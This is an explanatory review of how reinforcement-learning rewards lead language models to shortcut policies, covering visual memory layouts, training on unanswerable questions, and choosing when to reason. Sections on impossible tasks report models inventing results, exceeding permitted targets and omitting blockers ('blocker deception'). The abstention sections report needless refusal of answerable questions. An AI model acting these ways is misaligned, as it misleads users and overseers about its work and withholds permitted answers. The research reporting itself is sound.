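where $w_k$ is the weight of task $k$ and $A^{(k)}$ the advantage on it. Suppose a uniform page leads to advantages of +0.5 on the standard task, −1.2 on the shrunken picture and +0.2 on the detail question. The average is

$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times (-1.2) + 0.3 \times 0.2}{1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3} = \frac{-0.28}{2.0} = -0.14$$

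so training makes that page less probable, even though two of its three answers were better than average. Without the shrunken-memory task the same page would have averaged +0.43, and training would have reinforced it.

The agent also writes its notes without knowing the budget. If the prompt had stated it, the agent could have written uniform pages for 512 tokens and used large headings only for 32. Any policy that can recognise the added tasks can likewise keep its shortcut on the original ones. This agent can't recognise them while writing, because the program shrinks the picture only after the notes are complete, and the detail question is about notes that already exist. The model can easily tell a blurred picture from a clear one when it reads, but by then it can no longer change the layout.

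### Accuracy with and without the added tasks

Shi and colleagues trained one version of the agent on all three tasks, a second without the shrunken-memory task, and a third on the standard task alone. Training each version took about 1,000 steps, or seven days on 32 graphics processors. They compared these versions with the untrained model on HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets: 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions also require combining facts, and Natural Questions and TriviaQA, whose questions mostly need a single fact. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for source texts of 10,000 tokens.

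| Training | 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens | 64 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 74.6 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.2 |
| Without shrunken memory | 61.3 | 58.3 | 48.5 | 41.2 |
| Standard task only | 62.2 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 32.9 |
| None | 56.6 | 56.8 | 55.9 | 37.5 |

Standard training made the model perform better than the untrained version when the picture was large and worse when it was small. This fits the shortcut account well. The prompt calls for large type on important facts, so the untrained model presumably makes at least some of them larger, and training on legible pictures doesn't reward it for continuing to do so.

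The 16-token scores are weaker evidence than the 64-token scores. Shi and colleagues tested 128 questions from each dataset, 512 in all, and averaged three runs, which reduces the randomness from the model's answers but not from the choice of questions. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3 points. At 16 tokens, the model with standard training scored 4.6 points below the untrained model, which could be chance. At 64 tokens it scored 14.8 points below, and at least 7 points below on every dataset. The order was the same at both budgets for source texts of 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, though the gaps were smaller. Each of the untrained model's scores corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 128, which suggests that it was run once, not three times.

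A larger model did not solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, which has about ten times as many parameters but received none of this training, scored 70.7% at 1,024 tokens and 44.3% at 16. At 16 tokens, the smallest budget, the small model trained on all three tasks scored almost 18 points higher.

### More than a blocked shortcut

Removing the shrunken-memory task lowered accuracy by 21.0 points at 16 tokens and by 13.3 points at 1,024 tokens, where the picture is large enough to make a uniform page easy to read. The loss at 1,024 tokens suggests that the task did more than discourage uniform pages.

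The extra benefit has several possible sources, which the experiment doesn't separate. The shrunken picture gives the model another answer to practise on for each set of notes. It is also harder to read, so a group may still provide a learning signal when every rollout gets the standard question right. The agent may also have learned to write shorter notes and select evidence better, which would help at any budget.

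The detail question also had an effect that the shortcut account doesn't predict. Adding it to standard training lowered accuracy by 0.9 points at 1,024 tokens but raised it by 8.3 points at 16, although the model always answered detail questions from a full-size picture. Shi and colleagues suggest that training on more varied questions helps the agent make better use of its evidence. They did not train a version that left out only the detail question, so its contribution alongside the shrunken-memory task is unknown.

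The poor low-budget scores after standard training could also have causes other than uniform formatting. Longer notes would have much the same effect, because doubling the length of a page halves the pixels available to each character, whatever the formatting. The version trained on the standard task was also never trained on blurred pictures, and it may have become worse at reading them. Counting the headings and words in its notes would test the length explanation, and giving those notes to a different reader would test the reading explanation.

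Shi and colleagues measured layouts, but their paper and its appendix report the results only for the untrained and fully trained models. In the untrained model's notes, correct evidence was about as dense in the top-level headings as in the body text. Full training, on all three tasks, multiplied its density in the headings by about 1.8 and its density in the body by about 0.46, while the headings remained far shorter than the body. Full training therefore produced pages whose layout reflects the importance of their contents. The claim that standard training produces uniform pages is still an inference from the accuracy scores.

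Shi and colleagues also tested whether position on the page matters by inserting the correct evidence into the fully trained agent's notes, either in a top-level heading or in the body text. Both placements generally raised accuracy, but the heading raised it more, and its advantage grew as the token budget shrank. In some cases, such as HotpotQA at 16 tokens, the insertion lowered accuracy because the added text enlarged the page, so everything on it had to be shrunk further to fit the budget.

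They also stripped the formatting from the agent's pages, in effect imposing the shortcut on a trained agent, and accuracy then fell faster as the budget shrank. For example, when asked who wrote the song "Put Your Hand in the Hand" with a budget of 16 tokens, the agent could still read "Gene MacLellan" in large type on the formatted page, but it answered "Greg Brown" from the unformatted one. These tests show that a uniform page lowers accuracy at small budgets, but not whether the agent would have learned to write one.

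One test suggests that the choice of content matters more than the formatting when the image is large enough. GPT-4o, which had no part in writing the notes, scored 87.7% on HotpotQA questions using MemOCR's pages and 84.4% using the same agent's pages without the layout. It scored 65.6% using notes from Mem-α, an agent that keeps its memory as text.

### How far the result carries

The paper compares MemOCR with MemAgent, which also learned to take notes by reinforcement learning but keeps them as text. With a budget of 16 tokens, MemAgent scored 31.6% and MemOCR scored 62.2%. But Shi and colleagues had kept only the first 16 tokens of MemAgent's notes. When they used a summary instead, MemAgent's score rose to 58.5%. MemOCR's lead was then 3.7 points at 16 tokens and 7.8 at 1,024, so a well-made text summary lost less from the tighter budget than the picture did. The added tasks made a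 large difference to an agent that stores pictures, but these results don't show that pictures are the best way to store notes under a small budget.

The choice of training questions also mattered. When Shi and colleagues trained on Natural Questions instead of HotpotQA, accuracy at 16 tokens rose from 27.3% to 45.3% on Natural Questions but fell slightly on HotpotQA, from the untrained model's 33.6% to 32.8%. At 1,024 tokens, HotpotQA accuracy fell from 67.2% to 53.9%. Training on HotpotQA improved accuracy on both datasets. A layout learned on questions that need one fact apparently doesn't suit questions that need several.

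Some of the agent's mistakes suggest a cruder rule than ranking evidence by importance. One question asked which of two people, Hrag Vartanian and Hovsep Pushman, had the wider range of professions. The agent put both names in large headings and their professions in the body text, so at 16 tokens it could read the names but not the professions. Habitually putting names in headings would be a new shortcut, since it would pass the added shrunken-memory task whenever the answer is a name, though one example can't show how common it is. In another failure, the agent repeated itself until its notes on a line of shoes exceeded 2,000 characters, and the release date became illegible.

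Shi and colleagues caution that the learned layout may not suit planning, records of tool use or personal conversations, where different things count as important. The method also depends on the model's ability to read small text, and processing images adds some delay. Another limit is that the writing prompt includes the question, so the agent learned to rank evidence for a question it already had. That is easier than taking notes for a user who might later ask about anything.

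There is some evidence that the trained agent's skill transfers to conversations. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long dialogues, it scored 33.1 at 1,024 tokens and 15.6 at 16 without further training, against 23.8 and 3.1 for Mem-α. *MMMem* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) later used MemOCR's method as a baseline with two newer models, with the page written from the eight most relevant passages. With Qwen3.5-9B, the method did slightly better on LoCoMo than simply giving the model retrieved passages, by 47.5 to 45.0. It did worse on a test that combines pictures with dialogue, by 49.0 to 55.8, and on long documents, by 21.2 to 26.0. The pattern was the same with the other model. Neither model had MemOCR's training, so these results are better evidence about storing notes as pictures than about the learned layout.

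### Other ways to decide what stays legible

In *AgentOCR* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a program renders the whole record of past observations and actions as a picture, so the agent doesn't format its history itself. At each step the agent chooses a compression factor, and the program divides the number of pixels by it. A successful rollout earns a small bonus proportional to the logarithm of that factor. On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent finds and moves objects, a 3-billion-parameter model without the option to compress succeeded in 78.4% of tasks. With the bonus in every training iteration, the average factor rose to 4.91 and success fell to 45.3%. When Feng and colleagues applied the bonus only in every fifth iteration, the factor settled at 1.28 and success at 78.2%.

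GRPO's normalisation may explain why the bonus had such a large effect with a weight of only 0.01. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, and four earn 0.003 more than the others for compressing harder. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four rollouts had failed. This doesn't explain why the policy failed to recover once it began to lose tasks. Applying the bonus less often fixed the collapse without any new tasks. However, an average factor of 1.28 doesn't show whether the agent compresses more at some steps than at others, because a policy that chose 1.28 every time would have the same average.

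*Resolution as Attention for Efficient Agent Memory Perception* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much uniformity lowers performance. Each past interaction is rendered as a separate picture, and a small model scales each picture according to its relevance to the agent's next decision. The agent itself receives no training. On 200 office, analysis and programming tasks, scaling by relevance scored an average of 78.7 with about 38,200 tokens of history per task. Setting every picture to 85% of its full width and height scored 76.2 with about 38,700 tokens. The 2.5-point gap is modest, but it isolates the effect of layout better than MemOCR's ablation does, because the two conditions used the same agent and nearly the same number of tokens.

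Xiang and colleagues also report the sizes their small model chose at each stage of training, the kind of measurement missing for MemOCR's ablated versions. Before training, the model left nearly everything close to full size, with a median scale of 0.98. They then trained it to imitate a larger model's judgements of relevance, and the median fell below 0.5, which made many pictures too small to read. Reinforcement learning then spread the sizes across almost the whole range. When they used reinforcement learning alone, the model barely distinguished relevant interactions from irrelevant ones, and it scored 77.9 while using more than 44,000 tokens.

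Their reward assigns credit more precisely than MemOCR's. Each GRPO group varies the size of one picture and holds the others fixed, so the advantage reflects that one choice. In MemOCR, every word of the notes shares one advantage, so a good heading can become less likely because of a bad paragraph beneath it.

Other designs use a fixed rule, so they have no layout policy that could learn a shortcut. *ScrapMem* (2026) lowers the resolution of stored pages as they age. *OCR-Memory* (2026) stores an agent's whole history as images and restores a degraded image to full detail when it becomes relevant. Xiang and colleagues tested a version of OCR-Memory that halved the resolution of everything older than five rounds. Compared with giving the agent its full history as text, this lowered the score by 13.4 points with Qwen-3.8-27B but by only 1.8 with Kimi-K3. The effect of a poor layout therefore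 depends heavily on how well the model reads small text. For a model like Kimi-K3, a shrunken-memory task might need a budget well below MemOCR's 32 tokens before a uniform page reduced the reward.

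## Answering questions that have no answer

A model that answers every question avoids deciding whether the question has an answer. Training on mathematics problems rarely tests that decision, because nearly every problem in the usual training sets can be answered. One remedy is to add unanswerable questions and reward the model for abstaining (replying that it doesn't know). However, a model can also earn this reward by abstaining too readily.

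### Why rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Abstaining always earns 0, while a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average. Guessing is never worse, and it is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, GRPO discourages abstention. If two of eight rollouts answer a hard problem correctly, four answer wrongly and two abstain, the mean reward is 0.25. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong answer or abstention gets about −0.58. If none of the eight is correct, every advantage is zero, so no group of rollouts can make abstaining more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization also discourages abstention whenever its estimate of the expected reward is positive, because abstaining earns 0.

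Designers could subtract a penalty $c$ for each wrong answer. Answering then earns a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right, $p$, exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1. This helps with hard problems but not necessarily with flawed ones, because a model can be confident in an answer it reached by inventing a missing number. If every training problem is sound, a policy that always answers earns as much as one that first checks whether the question makes sense. Always answering is the shortcut policy, and an unanswerable question is a distinguishing task because it separates the two policies.

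### Making sound problems unanswerable

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made unanswerable problems by editing answerable ones. They took problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems mostly from mathematics competitions, and had OpenAI's o3-mini model alter each in one of five ways.

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | A problem about consecutive integers no longer says that they begin with 1 |
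| Make key information vague | "The set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" becomes a set of "some positive integers" |
| Add an unrealistic condition | Two lists of a polynomial's values swap their last terms, so neither list can reach its stated end |
| Refer to something absent | A problem about the hands of a clock asks for "the previous angle" |
| Delete the question | A problem about averages loses the sentence that asks for one |

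In the first example, someone erases one number from a list of consecutive integers, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. After ordinary training, a model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits if the list runs from 27 to 44, but the original answer of 7 also fits if the list runs from 1 to 69. A model trained on edited problems pointed out that many lists fit and abstained.

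Some problems are hard to edit this way without making the flaw obvious, as a clock showing 25:15 would, so o3-mini could choose the kind of edit or decline to make one. Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits valid, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roughly one in eight of o3-mini's edited problems was therefore faulty, and if a faulty problem still had an answer, training rewarded the model for not giving it. Even a valid edit can be debatable, because a reader might take the swapped terms in the polynomial problem for a misprint, correct them and solve the original.

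### What a 10% share changed

Shi and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, rather than GRPO, to train two models that had not learned to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two that had (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The model received a reward of 1 for answering a sound problem correctly or abstaining on an edited one, and 0 otherwise. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Because this instruction appeared with both sound and edited problems, the model couldn't use it to tell which were edited. The instruction also made the model more likely to try abstaining.

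Training only on answerable problems made all four models abstain less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of human-written word problems fell from 30% to 8%. When edited problems replaced 10% of the training set, the rates changed as follows.

| Model | Edited problems | Human-written word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
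| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 |

The loss of accuracy on sound problems was mostly small. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and its instruction-following version from 0.90 to 0.85. On MATH-500, the scores of the three Qwen models did not change. The largest falls were on AMC23, a competition with only 40 problems, where the four models' scores fell by between 0.03 and 0.10.

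Abstention is unlikely to explain the fall of 0.10. The fall occurred in the 1.5B mathematics model, which abstained on only 1% of the edited test problems and barely changed on the other accuracy tests. The test set is so small that 0.10 is four problems, so some of the fall may be chance, even though Shi and colleagues averaged eight runs.

### Why the right share differed between models

Shi and colleagues also tried shares of 1%, 30% and 50%. The table gives the rounded abstention rates, averaged over the unanswerable sets, for the two models that had not learned to follow instructions. The last column follows from the reward, as explained below.

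| Edited share | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Abstaining blindly pays if success is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.2 | 0.15 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% |

A 1% share of edited problems had little effect on any of the four models. The mixing threshold from the comparison of rewards should be low here, because abstaining on an edited problem earns up to 1 and answering earns nothing, so a shortage of practice is a better explanation. When only one problem in a hundred is edited and the model seldom abstains, few rollouts earn the reward for abstaining, and Shi and colleagues describe runs of only about 200 steps. At larger shares, the two instruction-following models often learned to abstain within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

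The same explanation fits the 1.5B model. At a 30% share, it abstained on about 90% of the unanswerable questions and kept its accuracy on the answerable ones, so it could often tell the two apart. At 10%, it had apparently not yet learned to use that ability. A longer run at 10% would show whether it needed a larger share or only more time.

Larger shares bring a new shortcut. Suppose the model can't tell whether a certain kind of problem is sound, a share $\lambda$ of such problems is edited, and the model solves a fraction $q$ of the sound ones. Abstaining on all of them earns $\lambda$ on average and answering all of them earns $(1-\lambda)q$, so abstaining pays when

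$$q < \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

If 10% of the training problems have no answer, training rewards the model for giving up on problems that it would solve less than 11% of the time, which lowers accuracy only slightly. At 50%, training rewards the model for giving up on every problem that it can't confirm has an answer.

When edited problems made up 50% of the training data, accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53. The two models that declined may have abstained needlessly, or they may have had too little practice in mathematics, since the edited problems replaced half of the sound ones. Counting abstentions on the answerable problems would distinguish between these explanations.

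### Judgement or a habit of abstaining

The 1,032 factual questions came from SelfAware and were all unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located. The models had trained only on mathematics, so Shi and colleagues took their high abstention rates as a sign that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, not just surface cues.

The test does not fully support that conclusion, because a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 1.00 on this set. Three of the four models also abstained more on factual questions than on edited mathematics problems, which is odd because they had trained on the mathematics problems but not the factual questions. They would show the same pattern if they had learned to abstain whenever there was nothing to calculate.

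Testing on answerable factual questions too would show whether a model has learned to judge each question or just to abstain out of habit. Suppose two models both abstain on 94% of the unanswerable questions, but one also abstains on 5% of the answerable ones and the other on 90%. A test set of only unanswerable questions would give them the same score. Mathematics offers a partial check. Qwen2.5-7B answered 88% of GSM8K correctly after training with edited problems, so it can't have abstained on more than 12%.

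A model can score high on SelfAware without further training. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 82.3% of the same kind of questions before they trained it. But on their own mixed test, it abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and 18.8% of the answerable ones, which is worse than abstaining at random.

### Abstain-R1 and the price of needless abstention

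Liang and colleagues first trained that model to imitate 4,600 demonstrations written by DeepSeek-V3, which included abstentions followed by an explanation of what was missing. They then trained it with GRPO on Shi and colleagues' problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

The new reward addressed two weaknesses of the earlier one. Abstaining on an answerable question scored −1 and a wrong answer scored 0, so the model could no longer abstain on hard problems without penalty. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned only 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a small verifier model judged that the response correctly explained what was missing. If 30% of questions are unanswerable, a model that abstains on everything earns at most 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 per question, excluding the formatting points any policy can earn, while a model that answers everything earns at least 0.

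The table gives results in percent on Abstain-Test, about 2,900 questions drawn mostly from the same sources as the demonstrations.

| Version of the 3B model | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2 | 23.2 | 50.4 |
| Demonstrations only | 51.9 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
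| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| Full training, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |
| Full training | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |

Full training made the model more selective about when it abstained. The untrained model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, while the fully trained model abstained on answerable questions far less often. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved much of this improvement without any training, raising abstention on unanswerable questions to 59.2%. With these examples, however, the model gave correct explanations for only 44.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% after full training.

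Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The version trained without unanswerable questions is a better comparison, and it reached 67.5%. If needless abstentions account for the whole 10.3-point difference, the model could have correctly answered about half of the answerable questions it declined, even though they were harder than average.

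The penalty mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. Removing it raised needless abstentions from 20.4% to 36.2%, but also raised correct ones from 68.1% to 82.4%. Halving it gave 22.8% and 63.9%, both worse than with the full penalty, so differences of a few points in these results may well be due to chance.

The gain was much smaller on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test that the model had not trained on. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and needless abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

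### DeclineCraft: a test with both kinds of factual question

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) includes answerable questions for comparison, which the all-unanswerable set lacked. The researchers used a language model to generate 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions from the wiki for the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki first documented after March 2025, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. The tested model sees five passages from the older wiki, which might describe iron and gold horse armour but not copper.

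An abstention counts as correct only if the model admits it doesn't know. Some models instead answered that copper horse armour didn't exist, which neither the passages nor their training could establish. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it separately. Premise denial would earn a reward from a verifier that accepted any failure to give an answer, but not from one that checked for the exact words "I don't know".

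Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had tuned to abstain. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, learned by preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The third, Abstain-R1, learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for each rollout. Abstain-R1 needs its own prompt, so they also ran its untuned starting model with that prompt. The table gives abstention rates in percent. The two approximate figures come from comparing overall accuracy with accuracy on the questions attempted.

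| Model | Tuning to abstain | Unanswerable | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 35.7 | about 2 |
| Trust-Align 3B | Preference optimisation | 89.3 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 57.0 | about 4 |
| Trust-Align 7B | Preference optimisation | 89.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Abstain-R1's prompt | None | 75.7 | 24.1 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | Demonstrations, then GRPO | 87.7 | 26.9 |

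The two Trust-Align models did very well on the unanswerable questions, but they also abstained on more than half of the answerable ones. The questions they skipped were only slightly harder than the rest. On the 395 answerable questions where Trust-Align 3B abstained, the other models in the study averaged 65.7% accuracy, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions. Missing evidence can't explain most of these abstentions either, because the five passages included the relevant one for 91% of the answerable questions. The models had been trained to answer only from documents, and on this test that training made them abstain almost by default.

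Abstain-R1 did better, though most of the change came from the prompt, which alone raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 75.7%. Training added another 12 points while raising needless abstention by less than 3 points, so it improved the model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, even on a subject and a format it was not trained on. Its accuracy over all answerable questions was still only 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the untuned model with the ordinary prompt.

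Thakur and colleagues conclude that tuning moved the three models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving on it. They define the trade-off by the best results of the 40 other configurations they tested, many of them much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% while abstaining on only 21.3% of the answerable questions. But it was the only one of the 40 that abstained on more than 8% of those questions, so there is little to compare the tuned models with in that range. The result is good evidence that the tuned models didn't surpass the best untuned ones, but weaker evidence that tuning taught a 3B model nothing. The comparison with the same prompt suggests that Abstain-R1 did learn something from tuning.

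An instruction can also produce the habit of declining. When Thakur and colleagues told six models to answer only from a single retrieved passage, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of these additional refusals were reasonable, since the passage often didn't contain the answer. Still, the models' judgement would have looked near-perfect on a test with only unanswerable questions.

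### Agents with impossible tasks

When an agent can't find an answer, searching further sometimes makes it less likely to abstain correctly. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of search when the first passages seemed insufficient. Averaged over the 40 configurations, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than a point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B at first correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After more searching, it found a page about the Magma Cube, assumed the two were the same creature, and answered from that page. The extra rounds also added text and a prompt to reflect, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the fall in correct abstention.

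An impossible task creates the same reward problem for an agent as an unanswerable question. If the reward depends on finished work, admitting failure earns nothing, while a false claim of success earns the reward whenever the verifier fails to detect it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training gpt-5-thinking against this by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

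Some of the tasks were coding tasks that were too large or had an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools the agent needed or made them return error codes. In the rest, it removed something essential from the user's request, such as the image a question was about. Earlier models had invented results in all three situations.

The table compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3. For the first three tests, it shows the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or knew, so lower is better.

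| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with obstacles | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Questions with the image removed | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench, share of cases recognised (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The gains were largest on the tests that most resembled the added training tasks. The improvement on AbstentionBench, a separate collection of flawed and unanswerable questions, was only 0.09, and gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain in nearly half of the cases where it should have. The two models also differ in much more than this training, so the comparison can't show how much the impossible tasks contributed. The figures also don't include how often the newer model gave up on feasible tasks, which is the agent's version of needless abstention.

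Impossible tasks are harder to build for agents than for question answering. The obstacle has to be real, because an agent that finds a legitimate way around it should be rewarded. The agent also has to discover the obstacle while working on the task, rather than from an obvious cue at the start. Pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a needed file exists would meet both conditions, and would also show when an agent gives up on a task it could have completed. Coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass serve a different purpose, which is to detect cheating.

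Instead of admitting failure or inventing a result, an agent may exceed its permissions to get the task done. OpenAI tested for this when it announced GPT-6 Astra, using hard or impossible tasks based on lessons from an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also kept testing for the older failures, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on coding deception and on a broken search tool.

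Improving one of these behaviours doesn't always improve the others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". An agent that does this may complete most of a task properly but leave the user to find out what is missing.

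OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This suggests that the models can often recognise and report an obstacle but don't do so by default, although the instructions may also make them check their work more carefully. The instructions help only where a developer includes them. To change the default by training, a designer would have to reward accurate reports of real obstacles and include enough tasks without obstacles that a model loses reward by inventing them.

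## Always reasoning at length, or never

Many language models can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Long reasoning helps with hard questions, but it takes time and computing power and often makes no difference on easy ones, so developers want a model to choose for each question. A model can avoid that choice by always reasoning at length or never doing so, much as it can decline every question instead of judging which ones have answers.

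### Accuracy against cost

*Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between accuracy and response length on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. On the MATH test, the model scored 83.1% with an average of 5,622 tokens per response. When a prompt made it skip the reasoning, it scored 70.4% with 1,256 tokens. On easier problems, the extra tokens may not improve accuracy. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) found that the same model scored 83.5% on GSM8K with 1,919 tokens, while a model of the same size that doesn't reason at length scored 85.7% with 447.

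Tu and colleagues found a simple way to make one model reason at length on some problems and skip reasoning on others. When they put three dots after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, the model sometimes closed the reasoning at once and answered. But it skipped reasoning about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, even when the prompt told it to decide by difficulty. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in a method they call AutoThink.

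AutoThink's starting reward gives a response that uses thinking (long reasoning) 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A direct answer earns 2 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If thinking succeeds with probability $p$ and answering directly with probability $q$, the average rewards are $p$ and $2q - (1 - q) = 3q - 1$. Answering directly therefore pays when

$$q > \frac{1 + p}{3}$$

Suppose the training questions come in two kinds.

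| Question | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Reward with thinking | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a policy that always thinks earns an average reward of 0.725, and one that never thinks earns 0.65. The intended policy, which thinks only on the hard questions, earns 1.10. It answers 70% of the questions correctly, against 72.5% for always thinking, and reasons half as often. But a policy could lose much more accuracy by answering directly and still earn more reward. On a question that the model gets right 95% of the time with thinking, answering directly earns more on average if it is right more than 65% of the time.

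### Why the policy drifts to one mode

Early in training, the policy hasn't learned which questions need thinking. Suppose it thinks with the same probability $x$ on every question. Its average reward is

$$0.725x + 0.65(1 - x) = 0.65 + 0.075x$$

which rises with $x$, so a policy that follows the average reward moves towards always thinking, even though the intended policy would earn 0.375 more.

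The rewards contain the information the policy needs. Direct answers earn 0.75 more than thinking on easy questions, and thinking earns 0.90 more on hard ones. But if the policy responds to both kinds of question alike, these effects mostly cancel, and the remainder shifts it toward the same mode on every question. The policy has to learn to tell the questions apart before one mode disappears. Once it thinks 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a direct answer to compare with the rest. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, calls this routing collapse and notes that this kind of training is stable when the policy uses a single mode for everything, but not when it mixes modes.

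The direction of the drift is harder to predict because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the example, if the policy uses both modes equally often and groups are large, this division changes the gap from 0.75 to 0.99 on easy questions and from 0.90 to 0.88 on hard ones. The net push then favours direct answers, although always thinking still has the higher average reward.

Tu and colleagues found that, with the starting reward, their model quickly collapsed into thinking on nearly every problem. When they added a small preference for brevity, it collapsed into never thinking. The preference lowered the reward for a correct response by only about 0.05 if the response was one standard deviation longer than the average correct response to the same question.

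### Keeping both modes in use

AutoThink's remedy is to make whichever mode is more common in a batch less rewarding. If $z$ is the share of rollouts in the batch that use thinking, the penalty on thinking is

$$\delta = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 2(z - 0.5))\big)$$

which amounts to subtracting $\delta$ from the reward of every thinking rollout. A similar penalty applies to direct answers when they are in the majority. In the example, and leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, always thinking loses its advantage when $\delta$ reaches 0.075, so the policy would settle at a thinking share of about 54%. The penalty is the same for every question in the batch, so it can't teach the policy which ones need thinking. It keeps both modes in the sample while the reward gaps on individual questions do the teaching.

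In the second stage, Tu and colleagues removed the penalty, leaving the original reward, and allowed longer responses. The share of responses that used thinking stayed balanced. A third stage added the preference for shorter responses. The table gives average accuracy and response length over five mathematics tests for two starting models.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
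|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6%, 10,633 tokens | 56.7%, 5,817 tokens |
| Stage 1 | 45.6%, 6,465 tokens | 50.8%, 6,666 tokens |
| Stage 2 | 51.4%, 7,295 tokens | 57.3%, 5,277 tokens |
| Stage 3 | 51.7%, 5,108 tokens | 55.7%, 4,893 tokens |

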